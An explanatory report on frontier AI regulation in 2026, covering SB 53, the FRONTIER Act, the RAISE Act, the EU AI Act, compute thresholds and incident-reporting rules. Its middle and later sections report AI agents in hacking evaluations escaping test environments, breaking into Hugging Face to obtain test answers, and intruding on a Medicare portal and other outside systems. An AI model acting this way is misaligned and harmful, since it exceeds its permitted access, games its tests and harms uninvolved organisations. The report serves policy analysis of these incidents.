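# Audits, Country Limits and Government Pressure: The Rules Facing AI Companies as Models Grow More Capable

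## AI regulation and its main forms

AI regulation is the body of laws, government orders and official programmes that govern how companies build and sell artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns particular uses, such as software that screens job applicants. A newer branch concerns the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, and the worst harms those models could cause. California passed the first American law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes it as a milder successor to a bill the governor vetoed in 2024. The European Union's rules for the most advanced models began to apply in August 2025, and it gained the power to enforce them a year later. The US Congress has passed no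 equivalent. Its leading proposal, the FRONTIER Act, dates from July 2026 and is still being revised.

### Frontier models and catastrophic risk

California's statute (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026) both define a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A foundation model is a general-purpose model that learned from broad data and can adapt to many tasks. The count includes later rounds of training as well as the first. A supercomputer that performs a billion billion operations a second would need about three years to perform 10^26.

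Regulators use training compute as a proxy for a model's abilities because, before training, a company knows how much computing it plans to use but not exactly what the model will be able to do. California's legislators wanted that kind of certainty, so they told the state officials who review the definition each year to consider whether a company can apply it before training starts and whether outsiders can verify the result.

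These laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The House bill adds cyber weapons to the first category. Both texts exclude information that people could easily find elsewhere. Ordinary harms from AI, such as bad medical advice to one patient, are therefore left to other laws.

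### Hosted access and released weights

Model weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who has them can run the model. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud partner's can sell access to the model without handing it over. Every request then passes through machines the company controls, so the company can refuse it, record it or cut off the customer.

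In June 2026, Anthropic sold one underlying model in two forms, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Claude Mythos 5 went to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers with some safeguards lifted. Claude Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards that passed risky requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to an older, weaker model. Both forms had the same weights, and their safeguards could differ only because the model was hosted.

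A developer can instead publish the weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the open-weight model, train away its refusals and share copies. The state can still require a safety plan or an audit from the developer, or fine it, but an order to stop the model affects only the developer's own download page and servers. A ban on serving a given country has little effect once people there have the file. Theft of the weights has the same result, which is why both the California law and the House bill require large developers to explain how they secure unpublished weights. The House bill can also require a new risk assessment when a developer releases weights, which is close to the last point at which a check can change the outcome.

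### The forms of rule

Governments have six main ways to constrain a frontier AI developer. The FRONTIER Act would combine three of them (publication requirements, audits and stop orders) in one statute, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

| Form of rule | What the developer must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Publish and report | Post a safety plan, describe each new model and tell officials about serious incidents | In force in California |
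| Be audited | Let an outside body check its conduct against a stated standard | Proposed nationally in the FRONTIER Act |
| Be tested before release | Give government testers access before the public has it | Voluntary in the United States |
| Be ordered to stop | Suspend, restrict or withdraw a model | Available to the EU since August 2026; proposed in the FRONTIER Act |
| Be barred from serving some countries | Withhold a model or technology from foreign users unless it has a licence | In force through US export controls |
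| Be pressed through contracts or requests | Accept conditions attached to government business, or do as officials ask | Needs no new law |

These forms are easy to confuse in news coverage, partly because words like "testing" can mean either an evaluation or an audit. An evaluation measures a model. In October 2026 the company Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions in the grey area between useful and dangerous work, which it developed with the US government's testing centre. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that the best of roughly 30 frontier models got about 67% right, and that models usually answered even when they had flagged a question as open to misuse. Those figures measure how models behave, not whether any developer kept a promise to add safeguards.

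The FRONTIER Act would require large AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year to check that they follow their own published safety plans. A company with a dangerous model and a lax plan could pass this audit, so the bill adds a separate review of whether the largest developers' plans are good enough.

Some rules require approval before a product's release, while others penalize violations afterwards. An American drug company may not sell a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Neither California nor the EU requires such approval for frontier models. In California, a developer must publish a report before or when it releases a new model, but it needs nobody's permission. If it breaks the law, the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. Penalties work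 reasonably well for hosted models, which a company can change or withdraw, but much less well for open weights. Among existing American tools, export controls come closest to approval, because a company that needs a licence must wait for it.

The last distinction, between voluntary and binding rules, is less clear than it looks. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary programme in which companies may give the government access to powerful new models for up to 30 days before release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The government can invite companies to take part but cannot compel them, as Stanciuc (2026) noted in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* when officials finished the framework in August. A month later, the White House still had not published the framework, CBS News' *White House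 framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

California's SB 53 falls between voluntary and mandatory regulation. The major developers were already publishing safety plans voluntarily, but the legislature found their reporting too uneven. The law now requires large developers to publish a plan and follow it. Companies still write most of the content themselves, so a cautious developer takes on heavier legal duties than a careless one. The EU has a similar mixture, since companies can choose whether to sign its code of practice for general-purpose models, but the duties the code helps them meet are legally binding.

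### The bodies involved

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests AI models by agreement with their developers. It cannot demand access to a model or block its release. CAISI signed agreements with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic in August 2024, and has since renegotiated both to suit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed in May 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) notes that the new agreements allow tests before and after release, and that developers may supply versions with some or all safeguards removed.

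CAISI is also small. An Associated Press investigation, carried by Independent en Español as *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that the White House had recently asked its staff to report informally to one of its offices. *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reported that President Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in September 2026. CAISI is now officially CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

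The Commerce Department also contains the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has far more legal power because it runs export controls. Under these controls, a company needs a government licence before it can provide certain technology to certain countries or people. The bureau can grant or refuse the licence, and violations carry penalties. To restrict a model, the bureau only has to show that the technology falls under its controls, not that the model is generally unsafe. In June 2026, the government used export controls, not an AI safety law, to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline.

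The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests AI models, as CAISI does. It evaluates frontier models with their developers' cooperation and publishes findings, but it cannot order changes. Its influence comes from its results. For example, when OpenAI (2026) explained a serious security incident that July, it cited the institute's evidence that recent models can sustain long and complex hacking operations.

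The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, both tests models and enforces the rules. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand information, request access to a model, require a developer to reduce a risk and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It can also ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses such a request risks a fine. Access can include source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The office prefers to begin with technical discussions, and it told companies that these would continue after August.

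### Why capability drives the demand for rules

Two events in 2026 turned a mostly theoretical worry into a practical one. One came on 7 April, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but declined to sell it to the public. Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave access to a group of launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, so they could find and repair their own weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

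Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* attributes Mythos Preview's hacking skill to the model's general ability to understand and change complex software. Anthropic had not built a specialised hacking model. This is a problem for regulation by use, because the dangerous skill came with the ordinary commercial one. A rule that covers only products sold for hacking would have missed the model, while a rule based on general capability would have covered it. No law required Anthropic to hold Mythos Preview back, and a competitor with the same model could have released it immediately.

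The second event became public on 16 July, when Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data sets, disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agent was its own. Several of its models, including one it had never released, had been taking an internal test of hacking ability in a closed environment. They found a way onto the internet and then into Hugging Face's servers, where they obtained solutions to the test. OpenAI had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It later found that the models had also used accounts on four other services.

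The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. On 30 July, the company reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that three of its models had entered the real systems of three outside organisations. In the most serious case, a model reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. The two organisations Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything.

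The cases differ in a way that affects what a rule should target. OpenAI's models broke out by exploiting an unknown software flaw. Anthropic's models used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake, after their instructions told them there was none. Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training. The open connection mostly supports that view, but one older model carried on after its own written reasoning had identified the target as real. Better-sealed test sites would address the open connection but would do less to stop a model that keeps attacking a real company.

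The incidents all happened during testing, so a rule that takes effect at release would have come too late. They also fell far below the legal threshold for catastrophe, since neither company reported injuries, or losses anywhere near $1 billion. But they showed that current models can carry out real intrusions without anyone directing them at the victim, which until then had been mainly a forecast. California's legislature had listed hacking and loss of control among its reasons for SB 53 in 2025.

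The incidents sped up a debate that was already under way. The White House had ordered its testing framework in June. On 23 July, a Democrat and a Republican in Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large developers to be able to shut down their most powerful models on government orders. They cited the Hugging Face breach, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an account from the education company DeepLearning.AI, dates the draft to 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the breach. The bill's duty to report incidents applies only outside structured testing, so it would arguably not have covered the breach.

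## Which companies and models the rules cover

Any frontier AI law would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into outside systems in 2026. A start-up with billions in funding and almost no customers is harder to classify, as is a Chinese laboratory that publishes its models' weights. Lawmakers sort developers by the compute used to train a model and by the company's revenue and spending on AI development. American rules mostly use compute to decide which developers the law covers, and revenue or spending to decide which of those have heavier duties.

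| Rule | Training compute | Test of company size | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 operations | None | In force |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10^26 | Same as California | Takes effect 1 January 2027; many duties start in 2028 |
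| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 | "Large": over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending in 36 months. "Very large": over $5 billion and at least $10 billion | Bill in the House |
| Anthropic's framework | More than 10^25 | Over $500 million a year in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | Company proposal |

The 10^26 figure predates all of these American laws. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that it matches the threshold in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025. California still adopted the figure, and Illinois used the same compute and revenue figures in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. A Utah bill with the same two numbers died in the state senate after the White House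 called it unfixable, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

New York's legislature originally covered models whose computing exceeded 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) explains. The governor then negotiated an amendment that dropped the cost test. It also replaced a compute-based definition of a large developer with California's revenue test, which narrowed the group with the heaviest duties, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) exempts the state's accredited colleges and universities when they do academic research. California's statute has no such exemption in its definitions.

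Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", the label that brings the strictest duties. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also give the label to a model below that threshold, based on factors such as its test results, its size and how many businesses use it, whereas the American statutes give officials no comparable discretion.

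### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Each tier of the FRONTIER Act adds duties to those of the tier below. Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations is a frontier developer. It must publish a report on each model it releases and tell the government about serious incidents. Large frontier developers must also have a safety plan and a yearly audit, and very large ones must also have a licensed assessor separately review their precautions.

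To enter either of the two upper tiers, a company must pass both the revenue test and the spending test, which are measured over 36 months. The revenue threshold for the "large" tier is $50 million, or less than $17 million a year, which is far lower than California's. The spending test mostly determines which companies qualify. In the text published by the U.S. House of Representatives, spending covers development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security and evaluation, but not the cost of running finished models for customers. Revenue means everything the company earns, from AI or anything else.

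Three invented companies show how the tests combine.

| Company | Largest training run | Revenue, past 36 months | AI spending, past 36 months | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder, a research start-up | 2 × 10^26 | $40 million | $3 billion | Frontier developer |
| Birch, an established software group | 3 × 10^26 | $30 billion | $6 billion | Large |
| Cedar, a major AI laboratory | 5 × 10^26 | $9 billion | $14 billion | Very large |

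Alder spends three times what the "large" tier requires, but it needs neither a safety plan nor an audit because its sales are too low. Another $11 million in sales would move it up on the first day of the following month, and it would then have 90 days to comply. Birch earns more than three times as much as Cedar but stays in the middle tier because it spends less on AI.

A company like Alder is plausible. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up that OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. Under the bill, the Commerce Department could still order any frontier developer, including such a company, to stop using a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but nobody outside the company would have checked its precautions beforehand.

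The sponsors have already narrowed this gap. Their June discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, counted a company as a frontier developer only if it had more than $50 million in revenue, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) points out. That draft would not have covered Alder at all. The July bill removed the revenue test from the lowest tier but kept it for the other two. It is hard to see what the test protects there, since a company that can find $1 billion for AI development can afford an auditor.

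The framework Anthropic (2026) published in June avoids this problem by requiring a company to meet either a revenue or a spending threshold, rather than both. If Alder had spent $1.4 billion of its $3 billion in the past year, it would be subject to the full set of duties. Anthropic has since turned the framework into a draft bill for Congress, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). California's test has a similar but larger gap than the FRONTIER Act's, because a company can earn $499 million a year and still fall below the threshold.

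Ownership creates another gap. Most of these rules add in the revenue of affiliated companies, so that a rich parent cannot avoid them by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with little revenue. California's law counts both direct and indirect control. The FRONTIER Act's definition mentions only control "through an intermediary" and, read literally, leaves out a parent that owns the developer directly. This looks like a drafting error, which Congress still has time to fix. Rep. Lori Trahan, one of the two lead sponsors, released a summary of a rewritten bill on 19 November, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was still unpublished. The July figures may therefore change.

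### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

American rules count training after a model's first run towards the threshold of 10^26 operations. This includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and the training rewards its successes. Developers can now use a great deal of computing in these later stages. A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations in its first run and another 3 × 10^25 in reinforcement learning is a frontier model, although neither stage passes the threshold alone.

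The computing total is less clear when two companies train the same model. Suppose one developer publishes the weights of a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, and a small firm downloads it and fine-tunes it with 10^24 more. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has personally used, or intends to use, enough computing to pass the threshold, so the small firm doesn't qualify. The FRONTIER Act and the Illinois law lack that wording, so a court could conclude that the small firm has trained a frontier model because the combined total is above 10^26. The European Commission settled the equivalent question in its 2025 guidelines, which treat a company that modifies someone else's model as a new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computing.

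None of the American totals includes the computing a model uses when it answers. A developer can often get better results by letting a finished model work longer on a problem, without adding to the total.

### Models kept inside the company

The American laws apply to a developer once it starts training, before it has anything to release. California, New York and Illinois also require large developers to assess the risks of using frontier models internally. The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring assessors to examine internal use, and its stop orders could cover that use. Both the state laws and the FRONTIER Act would therefore cover the unreleased OpenAI model that took part in the Hugging Face break-in if its training passed 10^26 operations.

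In California, a developer must publish a report on a model only once it makes the model available to someone outside the company. A company could use a powerful model for its own research for a year without publishing anything about it, although a large developer would still have to send the state regular summaries of the risks. The EU's rules apply mainly to models that companies place on the European market, so they apply less to models that stay in-house.

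### When smaller models catch up

The Chinese company DeepSeek gave an early demonstration of this problem in December 2024. According to its technical report, DeepSeek-V3 used about 37 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or piece of a word) and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. A common estimate allows six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

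That is about one-thirtieth of the American threshold and one-third of the European one. DeepSeek reported that the model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading American model, on several mathematics and coding tests. Those tests do not measure catastrophic risk. The estimate also leaves out earlier experiments and later training, but these omissions do not easily explain so wide a gap.

Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. The small model's total then leaves out most of the computing that produced its abilities. The FRONTIER Act deals with this only after an emergency, when a stop order against one model would extend to models later trained largely on its outputs.

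California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need new legislation. The first yearly review of the law's definitions is due by 1 January 2027, according to AGORA's copy of the statute. Anthropic expects that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall and suggests that a test of capabilities might eventually be needed.

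Under the FRONTIER Act, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. The same clause requires the official to set each threshold to cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and to consider advances in both hardware and algorithms. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise the compute threshold, because they bring more harmless models above 10^26 operations, but better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let models below 10^26 do what once took more compute. Until Congress lowered the threshold, the developer of a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would have no duties under the Act, and the Commerce Department could not use the Act to stop the model, even if the model could help someone build a biological weapon.

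### Foreign makers of open-weight models

As written, American law can reach foreign developers. The FRONTIER Act covers any entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", and it counts a model as deployed when the developer makes it available in that commerce for others to use or copy. A Chinese company that offers its weights to American users arguably meets both conditions. New York's law applies to models developed, deployed or operated even partly in the state, which could include a foreign model running on a server in Manhattan. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a model on the European market, wherever they are based, and its exemptions for open-source models do not cover models with systemic risk.

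The upper tiers of the FRONTIER Act are harder to apply abroad. AI spending counts only if the company paid it in interstate or foreign commerce, and in American law foreign commerce usually means trade between the United States and other countries. Money that a Chinese laboratory spends at home on Chinese engineers and data centres might not count towards the $1 billion threshold, so a large foreign developer could remain in the lowest tier.

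Penalties can also be hard to collect from a company that only posts a file on a public website, because it may have no American offices, customers or bank accounts to lose. Its financial records are harder to check, and American officials may have to rely on the company's own description of its training run. Foreign open-weight developers that want American or European business therefore have the strongest reason to comply.

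### Computing or companies as the trigger

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler recommended using compute as an initial filter to identify models worth examining. They noted that compute tends to rise with a model's abilities, and that it can be known early and checked by outsiders, as California's legislators wanted. They argued against using it alone to decide which precautions a developer needs. Sara Hooker was more sceptical in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), arguing that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. DeepSeek-V3, released a few months later, supports her point about change. It is weaker evidence against using compute as a filter, provided that someone can also examine models the filter misses.

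Fixed thresholds also cover more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10^26. They also tried a moving threshold that includes every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. It covered a steadier number, around 14 to 16 models a year. But a moving threshold can stop covering a model because a competitor has trained a larger one, even though the first model is no less dangerous than before.

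Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) for regulating companies rather than individual models, and suggested using spending on AI research and development to determine which companies are covered. Many of regulators' concerns, such as weak security or the use of unreleased models inside the company, involve how a company behaves across all its work, so rules for individual models address them poorly. A spending test also holds up better when training methods change, because a company has to keep paying for chips and researchers to stay at the frontier, whichever methods it uses.

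Revenue is a weaker trigger than spending. It shows whether a company can afford to comply, but a laboratory can build a dangerous model before it has any customers. Requiring a developer to meet several tests at once does not fix this, because each test exempts some developers. Replacing "and" with "or" in the FRONTIER Act's upper tiers would bring in Alder, but not a small company with a cheap but dangerous model that falls below every financial threshold as well as the compute threshold. Of the rules in force, only the EU's allow officials to designate such a model for the strictest duties.

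## Safety plans, public reports and incident reports required by law

A developer above California's thresholds has to write a safety plan, publish a report on each model it releases and tell the state when something goes badly wrong. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, explains why the state chose these duties. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions and gives officials ways to check their claims. The duties also give legislators evidence for later rules, which matters because acting early risks locking in bad rules, while waiting risks leaving the public exposed.

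### Safety plans and model reports

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires a large frontier developer to publish a frontier AI framework on its website and follow it. The framework must cover ten matters, including how the company decides that a model has a dangerous capability, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights and how it uses outside assessors. The law lets the company decide what level of capability counts as dangerous and which safeguards to use. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

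Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified model. A smaller developer's report covers little more than contact details, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer adds summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, the technical document that major developers usually publish with a new model.

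Companies may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years.

Large developers also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from using their models internally. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule if they tell the office in writing.

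New York's RAISE Act will impose nearly the same duties as California's law from 1 January 2027, but it requires each safety plan to describe "in detail" how the company handles each matter. Under the New York State Senate's text, large developers must also file an ownership statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of the office's running costs. Unlike California's emergency office, the new office has a general power to write further rules, including one that would require companies to send it their safety plans.

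The EU's Code of Practice sets stricter requirements for the plan itself. Under the version in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a company must define tiers of risk and justify the level it considers acceptable. It must also estimate when one of its models will pass the highest tier any of them has reached, a forecast that California does not require. The company must settle the plan at least two weeks before a model goes on the European market and, as BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains, give the AI Office a separate report on the model before release. Companies publish only summaries, and only where doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. The European public may therefore see less than the public in California, although European officials see more than their Californian counterparts.

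Section 4 of the FRONTIER Act would adopt California's arrangement nationally. The main difference is that the new Under Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for every plan, according to Rep. Trahan's office.

### When an incident becomes reportable

California's law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Three involve actual harm. In the first, a person dies or is injured because someone stole, altered or gained access to a model's weights. In the second, a person dies or is injured because a developer lost control of a model. In the third, a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The fourth requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around its controls, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happens during an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.

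A thief could therefore copy the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 until somebody was hurt. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025, late amendments limited most kinds of reportable incident to those that cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

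The four sets of rules also differ in who receives a report and how soon.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 | Not law |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office | Under Secretary of Commerce |
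| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, by severity | 15 days in the June draft |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline | 24 hours in the June draft |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover, under the AI Act | $1 million per violation per day |

California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has, so a company cannot delay the deadline by prolonging its internal investigation.

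In the EU, the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when the company becomes aware of it, even if the company only reasonably suspects that its model was the cause, as ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes. The company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. It then sends updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). The AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to report serious incidents whether or not they sign the code of practice. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* notes that the code leaves the criteria for reporting open, so companies have some room to decide which incidents qualify.

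The FRONTIER Act would drop the injury requirement, so theft of weights or loss of control would be reportable even if nobody was hurt.

The public sees very little of the incident reports. California exempts them from public records requests, and CalMatters (2025) noted that even the versions lawmakers receive may be redacted to hide what companies call trade secrets. From 2027, California's emergency office must send the legislature and governor a yearly report that combines and anonymises the information. New York's first such report is due in 2028.

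### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government website in June 2026 shows how these rules apply in practice. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It read internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

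OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of billions of agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, 29 days later, on 10 September. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts".

The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, and the agency's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September. Jose and Thomas (2026), in *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’*, reported that investigators would also examine why the government's systems had missed the intrusion.

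No law in force required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. SB 53 did not apply, because nobody died or was injured and the agent got around a third party's controls without deceiving OpenAI. New York's law had not taken effect, and it defines a reportable incident the same way.

The EU's code comes closest to covering this incident. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, a five-day deadline counted from 12 August would have expired on 17 August, more than three weeks before OpenAI's email. Whether the duty covered this agent depends partly on which model it ran on, because the EU's rules apply mainly to models on the European market. The FRONTIER Act might also have covered the incident, if a court accepted that an agent breaking into an outside system was a loss of control. The 15-day deadline in the June draft would have expired on 27 August.

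None of those reports would have gone to the Australian government. The EU's would have gone to Brussels and the FRONTIER Act's to Washington. California may pass incident reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and state agencies, but SB 53 does not mention victims or foreign governments. In Australia, OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament that notification was at their discretion and that they would welcome a law requiring it, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. In November, Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reported that the Australian Federal Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation. The government now plans a mandatory reporting law.

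A shorter deadline would also not have removed most of the delay. The agent's break-in happened 54 days before the date by which OpenAI had documented it, and all of these deadlines start only once the company knows something. Only a duty to monitor models would shorten the time before a company knows. The EU's code partly addresses the problem by having companies keep track of relevant information before an incident occurs, since records can otherwise be lost or overwritten.

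OpenAI itself has proposed such a duty. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reported that the company asked the state to require monitoring of models in training or evaluation for conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The Medicare breach comes close to fitting that description. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* dates the statement to 22 August, at least ten days after OpenAI's security team documented the breach and 19 days before the company told Services Australia.

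### Compliance since January 2026

For the major developers, SB 53 mostly made existing safety plans binding. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, found that the plans it studied in 2024 all used capability thresholds, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. The plans also committed the companies to test for those capabilities and to strengthen security and safeguards as models approached the thresholds.

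In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Lily Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' safety plans against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted every good practice found in any of the plans would have scored 52%. Few plans set a numerical limit on acceptable risk or named a capability at which the company would pause development. The criteria are demanding and the study was done before SB 53 took effect, but the plans it scored are roughly what the law made enforceable.

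Incident reporting has given the public little information. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state concluded the Hugging Face break-in did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The San Francisco news site Mission Local adds that the law also did not cover intrusions by Anthropic's and Meta's systems that were disclosed later, or a May incident in which OpenAI agents hijacked a German website. The public knows about these cases from voluntary disclosures, victims and journalists.

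KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, attributes the gap partly to an exclusion for safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. But the statute's exclusion applies only to the category for deceptive models, and only when the evaluation was designed to elicit deception. The injury requirement did more to exclude the Hugging Face case. KQED is right that nobody in government can tell how many similar incidents companies have kept to themselves.

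No penalty under SB 53 is publicly known. The clearest test so far came in February 2026, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety plan required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the plan required those safeguards only for models that could also act on their own for long periods, and called the plan's wording ambiguous.

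### Companies writing their own standard

That dispute illustrates the main objection to these laws, that companies write the standards they must meet. A vague plan is hard to violate, and a company can replace a strict one if it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) scored SB 53 against ten principles, including safety and accountability, and found only partial or vague alignment. It also questions whether disclosure adequately addresses catastrophic risk.

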